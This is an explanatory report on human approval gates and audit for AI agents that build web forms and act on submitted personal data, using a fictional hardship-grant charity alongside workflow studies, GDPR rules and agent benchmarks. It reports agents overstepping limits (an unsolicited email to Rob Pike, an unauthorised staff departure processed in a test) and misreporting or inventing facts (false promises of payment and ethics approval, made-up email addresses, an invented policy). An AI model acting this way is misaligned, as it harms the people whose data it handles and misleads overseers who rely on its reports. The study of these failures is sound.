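# Human Approval and Audit of AI Agents That Build Forms and Act on the Personal Data Submitted

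## How an agent turns a form into actions on people

Organisations use online forms to take requests for things like grants, refunds, school places and medical appointments. The simplest forms only collect answers, and staff read them and decide what to do. Newer software connects the form to a series of automatic steps. Because language models can now operate other software, a single system can write the form, build the steps that follow it and read what people submit. People give these systems facts about their health, money or family, and may get a response before any member of staff has read the form. Human approval and audit are meant to keep someone accountable for what happens between submission and response. Approval means that a person agrees to an action before it happens, and audit means that someone else can check it afterwards using a stored record.

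A *submission* is one person's completed form, including free text and attached files. A *workflow* is a stored chain of steps that runs each time a certain event, its *trigger*, occurs. The arrival of a submission can be a trigger. The automation company Zapier calls its workflows Zaps, and its *Start an agent from a Zap* defines a Zap as a trigger plus one or more actions. *Automate Complex Data Collection Workflows*, a product page from the web form maker FormAssembly, distinguishes a standalone form, which collects information, from a workflow, which manages everything that follows. A *downstream action* is any step after a submission that changes something outside the model, such as an email, a record update, a payment or a refusal. Much of the information a workflow handles is *personal data*, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.

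A fixed automation can do all of this without AI. It follows "if this, then that" rules, for example sending the tenants' leaflet if the applicant ticks "tenant". Somebody wrote that rule in advance and can reread it, and the same answer always gives the same result. An *agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps through software tools, rather than only writing text. n8n is an open-source platform for building workflows, and its *Build and manage agents* describes the loop that its agents run. The agent reads its instructions and the request, then picks a next step, which might be to call a tool, search stored files, hand the work to another agent or ask a question. It repeats this until it has a final response. n8n recommends agents for work that is too open-ended for a fixed workflow. Because the agent chooses its own steps, nobody has written down beforehand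 what it will do with a particular message.

Many real systems combine fixed steps with choices made by a model. In an example from a guide by UW–Madison, a new response to a Google Form starts the process, Google's model Gemini sorts the request into a type, and the status column of a spreadsheet changes to "pending review". The steps run in a fixed order, and the model chooses only the type of request. The guide calls this an agent, which shows how loosely people use the word. What the system is called matters less to the person who filled in the form than how much of the outcome depends on a model's choice.

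### A fictional hardship-grant form

In this example, a housing charity makes small hardship grants to tenants who have fallen behind with their rent, and receives 1,000 submissions a month. The charity and all its figures are invented. Under data protection law, the charity is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for that use. A manager gives an agent the charity's grant rules and asks it to make an application form and handle the submissions. The work then goes as follows.

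1. The agent writes the questions: name, address, contact details, income, rent owed, bank details, a free-text box headed "What has happened?" and a place to attach letters.
2. It publishes the form on the charity's website.
3. It builds a workflow with the form as its trigger, and connects that workflow to the charity's case system, email account and payment software.
4. A submission arrives, and a model reads the answers, the free text and the attachments against the grant rules.
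5. The model writes a case record with a summary and an assessment.
6. It emails the applicant, perhaps to ask for a missing document.
7. It prepares a payment or a refusal.

The first three steps happen once, possibly in an afternoon, and the other four happen 1,000 times a month. While building the workflow, the agent decides which questions are compulsory, how to turn the grant rules into instructions for the model, and what should happen when an answer is missing. It may also decide where the data go. Copilot, Zapier's building assistant, selects the connected accounts by itself. According to Zapier's *Use the power of AI to generate Zap workflows*, it looks first for an account that matches the user's email address, then for the one the user connects most often, then for any account the user can reach. When the workflow handles a submission, it makes decisions about one applicant, such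 as whether a blurred letter counts as evidence of arrears, what a rambling paragraph means, and how to word the email.

Handling can begin before the person submits the form. Jotform's *How to Initiate a Workflow Based on a User Action* (2026), from another maker of online forms, explains how to have a chat agent start a form-linked workflow once the conversation meets a condition set by the builder. In Jotform's example, the agent also helps the person fill in the form.

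A mistake the agent makes while building the form is repeated for every applicant it affects. Suppose the charity's rules bar a second grant from this fund within twelve months, but the agent writes an instruction to refuse anyone who has had a grant from any charity in that time. If 50 of the 1,000 people who apply each month qualify but have had a recent grant elsewhere, the charity turns away 50 eligible people a month, or 600 in a year. No single refusal looks odd, because the model is following its instruction. By contrast, if the model misreads the rent figure in one submission out of a hundred when handling them, it creates ten wrong records a month, with different errors that no single correction can fix.

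The building mistake is far easier to fix, because one person who spots the sentence before launch prevents all 600 refusals. But reading the design cannot show how the model will interpret a letter that an applicant has not yet written, so a check at one moment cannot replace a check at the other. *Design approval* is a person's approval of a form and its workflow before they go live or change. *Case approval* is a person's approval of a downstream action on one submission, and the step at which the workflow stops to wait for it is an *approval gate*. An *audit record* is a stored account of what the applicant submitted, what the system proposed, what a person approved and what was then done, detailed enough to reconstruct a single case.

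### How often public designs include a gate

Evidence on how builders arrange these steps comes from Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, who analysed 6,003 workflow templates that n8n users had shared publicly. They kept a template if it contained at least one language-model component. They dropped those with fewer than two working steps or no meaningful logic, and removed exact and near duplicates. The remaining collection covers all sorts of business, but a good part of it resembles what the charity's model does: pulling structured facts out of text was the main task in 18.34% of the workflows, and sorting items into categories in another 9.68%. (A language model assigned these task labels. The researchers checked 200 by hand and agreed with 192.)

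n8n saves each workflow as a file that lists its steps and their connections. Tang and colleagues wrote a program that reads the file, starts at every model step and follows the connections forward for up to six steps, looking for one that may touch an outside service. It then notes what lies between. A model step wired straight to a Slack message is a direct path. If a condition, a parser (code that turns text into separate fields) or some other check comes first, workflow logic mediates the path, and if a human-approval step comes first, a person does. Each workflow gets one label, and the human one takes priority: a single path through a person is enough to make the whole workflow "human-gated".

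| What the design allows | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model output reaches an outside service through workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Model output reaches an outside service directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path found from the model to an outside service | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| At least one path passes through a detected human gate | 167 | 2.78% |
| No model step that the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

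The 2.78% figure includes workflows in which the model takes no outside action. Among the 4,268 workflows where the program found a path from the model to an outside service, the human-gated share is still only 3.9%.

The labelling rules could make the figure too high or too low. Under the priority rule, the charity's workflow would count as human-gated if it asked a person before each payment, even if it emailed refusals by itself. The program could also miss a gate that somebody had improvised, because it accepted only strong signs, such as a dedicated approval step or the phrase "wait for approval". It ignored words such as "review" or "confirm", which may only describe the content of a task. Tang and colleagues inspected 200 workflows by hand and report that the program had read the paths correctly. But if that sample mirrored the whole, it would hold only five or six human-gated workflows,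 too few to estimate reliably how many gates the program missed.

The two large categories also need careful reading. "Outside service" includes databases and storage as well as email and messaging, so some of those 4,101 workflows may only add a row to a spreadsheet. Workflows in the "through workflow logic" category may not check whether the model was right. One invoice workflow that Tang and colleagues examined repairs the format of the model's output, searches for duplicates and compares the result with existing records, but none of these steps confirms that the extracted amount matches the invoice. For ambiguous cases, the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a person.

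Error handling is more common than human gates. Of the 6,003 workflows, 1,829 use error handling that the platform provides, and in 684 the researchers could trace it back to a model's output. They worked backwards from each error setting until they reached a model step, a tool or another error setting, and counted only the cases where the model came first. Among 5,383 steps with some form of error handling, 2,608 specify what to do if the step fails, often to carry on, and 1,854 try again. Only 111 halt the workflow with an explicit error. These settings respond to technical failures. A refusal that is fluent, correctly formatted and wrong raises no error, so they would not catch the charity's 600 mistaken refusals.

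The study also has limits that a better program would not fix. Public templates tend to be tutorials and demonstrations, and a charity that copies one may add an approval step before using it. The study does not cover private workflows, which handle most real applicants. The researchers examined files that record how steps connect, but did not watch any workflow run. They also did not select workflows for their use of forms or personal data. The counts are good evidence that people who share designs seldom include an approval gate, but they do not show how often organisations with real applicants go without one.

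### What current products do by default

Software defaults may matter more than templates, since a charity with no technical staff will probably keep the defaults. Zapier, n8n and Google all let a user describe a workflow in ordinary language and have a model build it. On all three, a person turns on the workflow or at least confirms that it should go live. None of them generally requires a person to approve each case by default.

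Zapier's Copilot, still in open beta according to its help pages, can design forms that feed tables and trigger workflows. Its default mode, "Auto-build", sets up as much as it can on its own, while "Ask as you build" waits for the user to confirm each suggestion. Zapier recommends "Ask as you build" for workflows that handle sensitive data, as the charity's does, but the user has to select it. In either mode the user clicks Publish, and the administrators of an enterprise account can also require their own approval before a workflow is published.

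Once live, a Zap runs to the end unless its builder has inserted a pause. Zapier's *Use Human in the Loop to pause Zap workflows pending human review* describes a step that holds the run until a reviewer approves or changes the data. For Zapier's separate Agents product, *Add approval steps to your agent's instructions* tells builders to write a sentence asking the agent to seek confirmation before continuing. This method is looser because the pause depends on the model following that sentence. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry, part of a public catalogue hosted at MIT, records that these agents, once configured, run in the background and involve the user only when they meet a blocker or an ambiguity, so a confident mistake would not prompt them to involve the user.

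n8n's chat-based Assistant can create, test and publish workflows, and it asks for confirmation before high-impact actions such as publishing or deleting. n8n also tells users to review what the Assistant has built before they rely on it. Builders can choose to require approval for individual tools while the workflow runs. As n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains, the workflow then pauses and sends a reviewer the name of the tool and the values the model would pass to it. If the reviewer approves, the tool runs with those values. Otherwise, n8n cancels the action and informs the model. The charity could require approval for the payment tool but not for the email tool. The same page suggests starting with review switched on and reducing it as confidence grows, but it doesn't specify what that confidence should be based on.

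In Google's Workspace Studio, Gemini builds a "flow" from a description. Google asks the user to review each step, optionally do a test run, and then click "Turn on". Google comes closest to an approval requirement tied to personal data. Under Google's *Require approval for flows*, an administrator can make users approve any step that shares data outside the organisation before the flow continues. This would presumably cover an email to a grant applicant but not an entry in the charity's own case file. The default is "Let user decide".

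## What the agent asks for and gathers

An approval step before an email or a payment comes after the applicant has submitted their data. If the form needlessly asked about epilepsy, the answer stays in the case system even if a reviewer stops a bad email. A *collection failure* occurs when an agent collects personal data it should not have, collects it without proper notice, or leaves it accessible to the wrong people.

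An agent can act wrongly even on data that the charity collected properly. For example, a tenant might enter her income and arrears, both of which the charity needs, and the model might misread the arrears and wrongly refuse her. Another tenant might get the right grant on time but have to enter a passport number that nobody used. He has no reason to complain about the decision, so the charity may never find out that it asked for data it didn't need.

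### What can go wrong on the grant form

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's data protection law, and the United Kingdom has a version with the same principles. Suppose it applies to the charity, and the agent's draft includes compulsory questions about health conditions and a national identity number, perhaps because other hardship forms have them. Under the *data minimisation* rule in Article 5, an organisation may collect and use only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose. A manager can test each question by asking whether any grant decision would change without the answer. The charity's rules depend on tenancy, income, arrears and earlier grants, so both questions fail this test.

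The health question also raises a problem under Article 9, which forbids using data about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, and a tenant facing eviction who cannot apply without ticking the box has little freedom to refuse. If the charity gave priority to disabled tenants, a question about disability might be necessary, but the charity would still need an exception. Article 9 does not cover identity numbers, although individual countries may set conditions for using them.

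The free-text box is harder to judge because "What has happened?" invites an answer like "I left my husband after he broke my arm", which contains health data about the applicant and an accusation against a man who has never seen the form. The charity can't control what people write, but it can ask a narrower question, such as "What changed in your income or rent?", and tell applicants to leave out medical details.

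When an organisation collects data from people, Article 13 requires it to tell them, among other things, who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal ground, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them, and what rights people have. If software alone will make a decision with serious effects, the notice must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. An agent could omit the notice or write one that is fluent but false, such as by promising deletion after six months when the workflow has no step that deletes anything. A false notice can do more harm than a missing one, because people who believe it may disclose more.

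The agent might also reuse the data. It has access to the charity's email account and could add every applicant to the fundraising newsletter. Article 5 bars an organisation from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. Counting applications by district would probably be acceptable, but asking people who can't pay their rent for donations probably would not. Even if the new purpose is compatible, Article 13 requires the charity to tell people before using their data for it.

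Finally, the agent may save submissions in a spreadsheet that anyone with the link can open, so that its other tools can read the file without a login. Article 5 requires appropriate security. Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". A system's default settings must limit collection, use, storage and access to what is necessary for the purpose, and must not open personal data to an unlimited audience unless the individual acts to allow it. The charity, as controller, has this duty even if the maker of the form software chose the settings.

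### A survey that agents designed and published

In 2025 the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gave a group of AI agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents had their own computers, internet access and a group chat. According to Tekofsky in *Research Robots*, the project's own account, the models were GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the survey in Typeform, an online form service, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the recruiting, first by email and then with a Twitter post.

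The agents had planned for 126 responses and got 39. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* explains why even those were useless for the planned analysis. The survey asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which the agents meant to use to assign people to 18 experimental conditions, but they never built the assignment step. They found out only when Opus exported the data at the end. The source is a timeline page with a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a warning about possible inaccuracies.

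Both accounts indicate that the agents also collected age and gender, and AI Digest's summary mentions education. These are modest data, but the question about the birth-year digit, which was necessary in the plan, served no purpose in the survey as built. AI Digest reports ages as a band, 25 to 34. If participants chose from ten-year bands, the band and the digit together would reveal nearly everyone's exact year of birth.

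The agents' early materials promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents could provide. GPT-5 made a separate survey with false promises of payment and an ethics review board, but never shared it. Tekofsky reports that the project's staff sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading people. AI Digest describes one correction, in which a staff member pointed out that the agents could not promise confidentiality because the Village publishes what they do. The agents then removed the promise and added a warning that responses would be publicly viewable. The warning made the notice accurate, but the answers were still public. That may be enough for a survey that anyone can ignore, but a tenant who needs the grant can't refuse as easily.

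Staff also told the agents to stop planning and start running the experiment, and paid for a larger Typeform plan. Neither write-up describes anyone reading the questions before the survey went out. Checking which step used the answer to each question would have revealed both the pointless digit and the missing experimental condition.

### The email to Rob Pike

Agents can also gather personal data without a form. Sonnet invented most of the addresses in its recruitment campaign, but by December 2025 a newer model in the same project was finding real ones. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs one case from the Village's public logs. On Christmas Day the agents' goal was to "do random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Go's code is on the code-sharing site GitHub,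 where adding ".patch" to the web address of a change displays its author's email address. The agent did this with one of Pike's changes and emailed him six paragraphs of gratitude, and he replied furiously in public. It had already written to two other well-known programmers that morning.

Anyone could have obtained the address, so it isn't obvious that the agent misused it. *Contextual integrity*, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, offers a way to decide. *Got a Secret?* (2026) summarises it as defining privacy through appropriate flows of information, governed by the norms of a context. Judging a flow involves considering who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells a doctor about a pregnancy and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the second flow breaks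 the norms of medicine, even though nobody lied or hacked anything.

The objection is that anyone may use public data. Pike contributed to a public project under an address that anyone could look up, and nobody betrayed a confidence. Admirers often write to famous programmers, and a human fan who found the address the same way and sent the same letter would hardly have wronged him. This rule is also clear, whereas people disagree about the norms of a setting, and few norms are settled for mail from AI agents.

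A defender of contextual integrity would reply that anyone can reach public information, but that this doesn't settle what they may do with it. Programmers attach addresses to their changes so that others can credit them and contact them about the code. A personal letter of thanks is fairly close to that use, but a letter that no person decided to send, written to meet a goal set for a demonstration, is further from it. The effort of writing also limits how many letters human fans send. The Village's agents, by contrast, had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them with factual errors, though many went to invented addresses. Willison objects that the project let agents write to strangers without human review, and he thinks a person should make the decision to take up a stranger's time.

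On balance, the use looks mildly wrong. The objection is a good argument against the idea that looking up the address was itself an intrusion, but it doesn't show that every later use is acceptable. The GDPR also limits how public personal data can be used, whether or not it applied to this email. Under Article 14, an organisation that obtains personal data from a source other than the person must normally tell them what the source was and whether it was public.

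A similar case involving the grant form is easier to judge. Suppose the charity's agent searches for an applicant's name, finds a public photograph of her on a beach and writes "recent holiday" in the case record. She posted the photograph for friends, and the agent has made it part of a decision about her rent without telling her. The photograph may also be five years old, which would make the note wrong.

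Adam Binksmith, the Village's co-creator, told Willison that the project had responded by changing the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited emails, and that it probably should have done so sooner. Willison at first thought it would be better to disable the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could register for another one. The project later added human approval. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now submit the recipient and content of a message before contacting a real person, and that staff approve it only if it should provide substantial value to that person. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt. Binksmith doesn't say that the agent must also submit the source of the address, so staff could approve a useful message without learning how the agent found its recipient.

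### How often agents use data they don't need

Researchers have measured whether agents limit themselves to necessary data, but mostly with agents working for the person who provides the data. In the tests described here, agents filled in forms, sent messages or shopped, and none designed a form. The tests still matter to the charity because its model writes emails and records from what applicants submit, and some applicants will have an agent fill in the form for them.

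*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a site for sharing code. Each task came with an invented chat, note or email thread that contained both the information the agent needed and sensitive facts it didn't need, such as an illness or an employer's name. Another model judged whether those facts appeared in what the agent typed. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in about 10% of tasks, the two Llama agents in 12%, and the three GPT-4 agents in 25% to 46%. When the prompt explained what counts as sensitive, with worked examples, the agents leaked in 6% to 18% of tasks but completed fewer tasks. Leaks were most common where the agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 22 of the 42 tasks that used the shop's contact form, compared with 1 of the 26 that added a product to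 a wish list.

A manager can't reliably predict whether a model will share a particular fact by asking it whether sharing would be right. Zharmagambetov and colleagues compared models' answers with their behaviour and concluded that the answers overstate how well the models protect privacy in practice. However, the scores they used for behaviour are identical to the task-success scores in their main results, which looks like a mistake. Compared with the privacy scores instead, the answers greatly overstate privacy protection for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (89% when asked and 54% in action, for the latter), are almost accurate for GPT-4 Turbo, and understate it for both Llama models.

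These models are now old. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) also points out that AgentDAM, by design, counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of the recipient and context. Under contextual integrity, this ignores most of what makes a flow acceptable. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead list, for each task, the protected facts and the outside people who must not receive them. They checked these lists against privacy laws and other policy texts, then had a language model judge them from three different attitudes to privacy and kept a fact only if all three judgments agreed.

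Guo and colleagues ran 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and shared documents. In one example, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a background-check record in its message to the hiring manager. The lowest leakage rate on a single run was 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework, and the highest was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so even agents that reliably finished their work leaked protected facts. But the researchers wrote instructions that made leaks more likely, without asking for the protected facts, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The rates therefore describe hard cases and don't predict how many of the charity's 1,000 monthly cases would leak.

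When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks on which Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked data at least once rose to 46.0%. One clean test is therefore weak evidence that the charity's workflow, which will run 1,000 times a month, won't leak data. Agents were also much better at protecting data that look sensitive. On average they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The bank details on the grant form may therefore be safer than an applicant's account of why she moved out.

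A form's questions also matter when applicants use their own agents to answer them. People can protect themselves from an intrusive form by skipping questions or lying. In an experiment in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), 50 people received a form with questions about personal information. Thirty-eight disclosed nothing, and the three who completed every field gave false details. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a form requires something that the user didn't supply but the agent can find elsewhere, for example in the user's online account. It reports an average unauthorised disclosure rate of about 37% across three agent frameworks and four kinds of form. The forms included visible text suggesting that extra information would be helpful, but no hidden instructions.

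That average depends on a strict definition, because Cheong and colleagues count every optional field as unauthorised. But people would expect to have a choice about optional fields. Even without the encouraging text on a medical intake form, agents with access to all the ordinary task materials scored between 31 and 77 out of 100 for over-disclosure, depending on the model. They also gave away relatives' details in almost every completed run. Marking the grant form's health question "optional" would therefore do little to protect an applicant whose agent fills in whatever it can.

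Some agents invented the missing answer. On a job application that required an email address, three of the six models made one up in every run. The test form rejected these addresses, but the charity's form might well accept a made-up identity number. By contrast, *Fara-1.5*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate computers, gives an example in which its agent stops at a required question and asks the user what to enter. In Cheong and colleagues' tests, explicit limits on what the agent could read and submit helped less than one might expect. Disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell to 30%. Checking each field just before submission removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the success rate further. The charity can delete the question from its form, though it can't install that check on an applicant's computer.

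### Submissions that anyone can read

Evidence about exposed data comes mainly from security firms that scan websites and apps that AI tools built from plain-language descriptions. These scans cover apps of all kinds, and none gives a separate figure for forms. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that two employees of the coding company Replit examined 1,645 apps featured on the website of Lovable, a competitor. They found 170, about 10%, that let anyone see users' information, including names, email addresses and financial details. The competition is a reason to treat their finding with caution, but a much larger scan by the German security firm Crissy Field found the same kind of problem.

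Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* examined 159,041 Lovable projects from a public web archive and found that 34,545 used Supabase, a database service. Of these, 24,664 (71%) returned records without a login. That share overstates the problem because some records, such as a shop's product list, are meant to be public. A better indication is that 7,403 sites had readable email addresses, though some may have been public contact addresses. One company's database exposed more than 1,000 passport records.

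In May 2026, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that another firm, Red Access, had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with four such tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*, citing a Wired article on the same research, says that 5,000 apps had almost no security and 40% exposed sensitive data. The two accounts disagree on what the 5,000 are, so neither supports a precise rate. Axios adds that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, the kind of default that Article 25 requires controllers to avoid. Futurism quotes Lovable's reply that an app's configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility".

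The creator may not know that anything is wrong. In the Supabase cases, a visitor's browser receives a key to the database, and separate rules have to limit which rows that key can read. If the agent never writes those rules, the form still works, but a stranger can read the whole table. A manager who submits a test application will see it arrive in the case system as expected. To catch the problem at design approval, the manager would have to try to open the stored submissions from a browser that isn't logged in.

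## Wrong actions on honest submissions

Even if the charity collects only what it needs and stores the answers safely, its agent can still take a *wrong action*. This is a downstream action that the facts, the rules or the person's choices do not support, even though nobody has attacked the system.

The usual automatic safeguard is a *format check*, which tests whether the model's output has the expected shape. On the grant form it might require a decision of "pay", "refer" or "refuse", a case number in the right pattern, and a number for the income. This stops an empty field, or the word "unknown" where an amount should be. But the check doesn't compare the income with the tenant's payslip, so any false value in the right format passes. The checks built into common tools for making agents don't solve this problem. According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), they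 cover basic construction, such as whether connected steps use compatible types of data, and miss defects in behaviour.

### Six kinds of wrong action

The simplest kind of wrong action comes from a misread answer. A tenant writes that her pay has fallen from £1,900 to £1,150 a month. The model records £1,900, which is over the charity's income limit, so she is refused. Untidy writing, a blurred attachment or a weekly figure in a monthly field can have the same result. A format check and a limit on plausible values would both miss this error, because £1,900 is an ordinary monthly income. The limit would only catch an extreme figure such as £190,000.

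The agent may instead read all the answers correctly but save them in another person's record. This can happen when it searches the case system by name and takes the first match. A format check accepts the other person's case number because it is genuine. Comparing the address and email on the submission with those in the record would catch most such mistakes. The charity already has both, so it doesn't need to start asking for identity numbers.

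In a third kind, the agent applies a rule wrongly to the right facts. Suppose a note from the trustees says that a one-off payment of backdated benefits doesn't count as income. A tenant who has just received such a payment sends a letter proving it, but the agent counts the money as income and refuses him. It may never have opened the note, or it may have opened it and applied it badly. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, found both patterns. In cases where agents misread a policy's criteria, they had opened 18.5% of the relevant policies on average, compared with 66.4% in cases where they filled in a field that contradicted the policy. A format check would accept the agent's decision, since "refuse" is a permitted value.

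An answer that was correct when the applicant gave it can be out of date by the time the workflow acts on it. A tenant applies on Monday owing £800. On Wednesday she emails to say that her sister has paid £500 of it, but on Friday the workflow still pays £800. She might also tick a box that lets the charity contact her landlord, then withdraw permission because he has started threatening her. Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but if the workflow doesn't check again before contacting him, it will write to him based on the consent she has withdrawn.

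An outdated "yes" has the same format as a current one, so the workflow has to check where its data came from and whether a newer version exists. In the tests on scientific workflows in *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), the controlling software detects a superseded version from *lineage*, a record of which earlier data something was made from, rather than by checking the result. The charity could compare versions just before each payment or email, but this would work only if someone had entered the tenant's Wednesday email in the case system.

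Retries cause a fifth kind of wrong action. The payment software sends a tenant £400, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The workflow treats this as a failure and tries again, as many public n8n workflows do, so she receives £800. The workflow can also mark the case "paid" before the payment fails and then not retry it, so she gets no money but the record shows that she did. A format check passes each payment request because each is correct on its own. A common remedy for duplicate payments is to give every intended payment a unique reference, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Finding a missed payment requires later comparing the case system with the bank's records.

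Finally, an agent can go beyond the task. Suppose the manager asks for a list of applications with missing documents, and the agent makes the list, closes every case older than thirty days and emails the applicants. A format check would allow "Close case" because it is a valid command, but the agent could not have closed the cases from an account without permission to do so. In a simulated personnel task in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long workplace rules, an agent running GPT-5.5 processed a staff member's departure without authorisation, then reported this as completing actions that the rules required. The AI Village agent's email to Rob Pike is a real case without an attacker, and nobody could withdraw the email once he had read it.

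### How one wrong record spreads

Suppose two tenants called Maria Santos apply to the charity. One lives in Harbour Court, and staff have approved a £600 grant for her that the workflow will pay on Tuesday. The other lives in Mill Road and applies on Monday with an income over the limit.

1. The agent reads the Mill Road submission correctly and decides on a refusal.
2. It searches the case system for "Maria Santos" and opens the Harbour Court record.
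3. It replaces the income and arrears there with the Mill Road figures, and changes the decision from "pay" to "refuse".
4. The change of status triggers a refusal email to the Harbour Court tenant, which quotes the other woman's income and arrears.
5. The workflow adds the Harbour Court tenant to a mailing list that a partner organisation uses to offer debt advice to people whom the charity has refused.
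6. It copies the record into a spreadsheet for the trustees.

Only the second step contains a mistake. The later steps process the record they receive as their builder intended, and every output has the right format. By Monday evening the Harbour Court tenant has lost her grant, a stranger has the Mill Road tenant's financial details, and the Mill Road tenant has heard nothing.

| Effect | Can the charity reverse it? |
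|---|---|
| The agent overwrites the Harbour Court record | Yes, if the case system keeps earlier versions |
| The Harbour Court tenant doesn't get her £600 on Tuesday | Partly: the charity can pay later, but her landlord may already have acted |
| She reads a refusal | No: an apology can only follow it |
| She learns the Mill Road tenant's income and arrears | No |
| The partner receives her name | Partly: it can delete the name, but not recall a message it has sent |
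| The trustees' spreadsheet shows a refusal | The shared copy, yes; downloaded copies only if the charity can find them |
| The Mill Road tenant receives no decision | Yes, by deciding her application, though late |

Restoring the case record wouldn't correct the copies that the workflow made in the mailing list and the spreadsheet. It could also do harm if the change back to "pay" triggered another automatic email. Comparing the two copies wouldn't reveal the error, because both came from the same wrong record and therefore agree. *Structure Before Intelligence* includes test cases of this type, in which a shared source makes two outputs wrong and no compulsory check flags the error.

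The disclosure and the false refusal became irreversible when the email left the charity's systems. If the mistake had stayed inside the case system until someone noticed it on Monday afternoon, staff could have undone nearly all of it.

### What tests on customer records have found

Several *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks, give agents customer records and written rules. The customers are invented and their requests are simulated, so researchers can count wrong outcomes without harming anyone. The results don't show how often the same mistakes happen in real organisations.

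Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 19 kinds of task in a Salesforce system filled with invented sales and service records. The agents could search these records but not change them, so the scores measure the judgement that comes before an action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It succeeded on 54% of tasks about business customers and 58% of those about consumers when the request contained everything it needed. When it had to get details from a simulated user, it fell to 35% and 30%. It was good at following a set procedure (83% and 90%), but no model passed 43.3% on tasks that involved checking something against company policy. (The paper's text gives the 54% as 57.6%, which is the figure from the database column of its own results. It is a plausible percentage in the wrong place, and a format check would have accepted it.)

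In the τ-bench family of benchmarks, the agent can also change records. In the original version, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline under a written policy, and its score depends mainly on whether the database ends up correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 scored highest, succeeding in 79% of attempts for the shop and 60% for the airline. It succeeded all four times on 58% of the shop tasks and 44% of the airline tasks.

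If GPT-5's failures in the shop had been spread randomly across tasks, only about 39% of the tasks would have succeeded four times in a row. The actual figure was higher because failures clustered on particular tasks, and 8% of the shop tasks failed every time. If the charity's model behaved similarly, an applicant with unusual circumstances couldn't count on a better result by applying again.

Cao and colleagues also found that between 27% and 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and setting, broke some requirement along the way, for example by telling the customer about a policy that doesn't exist. They used GPT-5 to judge the runs, including its own, although they also analysed 131 cases by hand. Some breaches matter more than others. One agent in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) skipped a compulsory calculator but correctly added $248 and $259 itself. An invented policy on the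 grant form is much worse, because a tenant might believe it and not appeal.

The τ-bench figures are rough. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the benchmark still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single right outcome, and that its way of combining scores overestimates performance. A later version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is closer to real office work. It has agents update bank customers' accounts under rules spread across roughly 700 linked documents. Current models still fail about half of these tasks. At the start of December 2026, the best scores on Artificial Analysis' independent *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranking were 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3.

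Zapier's *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is the benchmark most like the charity's workflow. Its tasks span 47 simulated applications, including email, spreadsheets and customer records. The agent starts from a single message and can't ask anyone a question. It passes only if it makes every required change correctly and none of the forbidden ones. An example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* resembles the Maria Santos case. The agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won, but the database also contains a Meridian Solutions and a Meridian Corporation, and updating the wrong one fails the task. The exchange rates include an outdated row, and the rule about whom to notify is in an old email.

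In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of the benchmark's tasks. By late November, Zapier listed a top score of 56.32%. The top score on personnel tasks, which involve records about people, was 43.33%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models are clearly better, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Zapier has revised the benchmark since April. Shepard and Salimans had also made tasks harder when the models of the time passed them too easily, which lowered the first scores.

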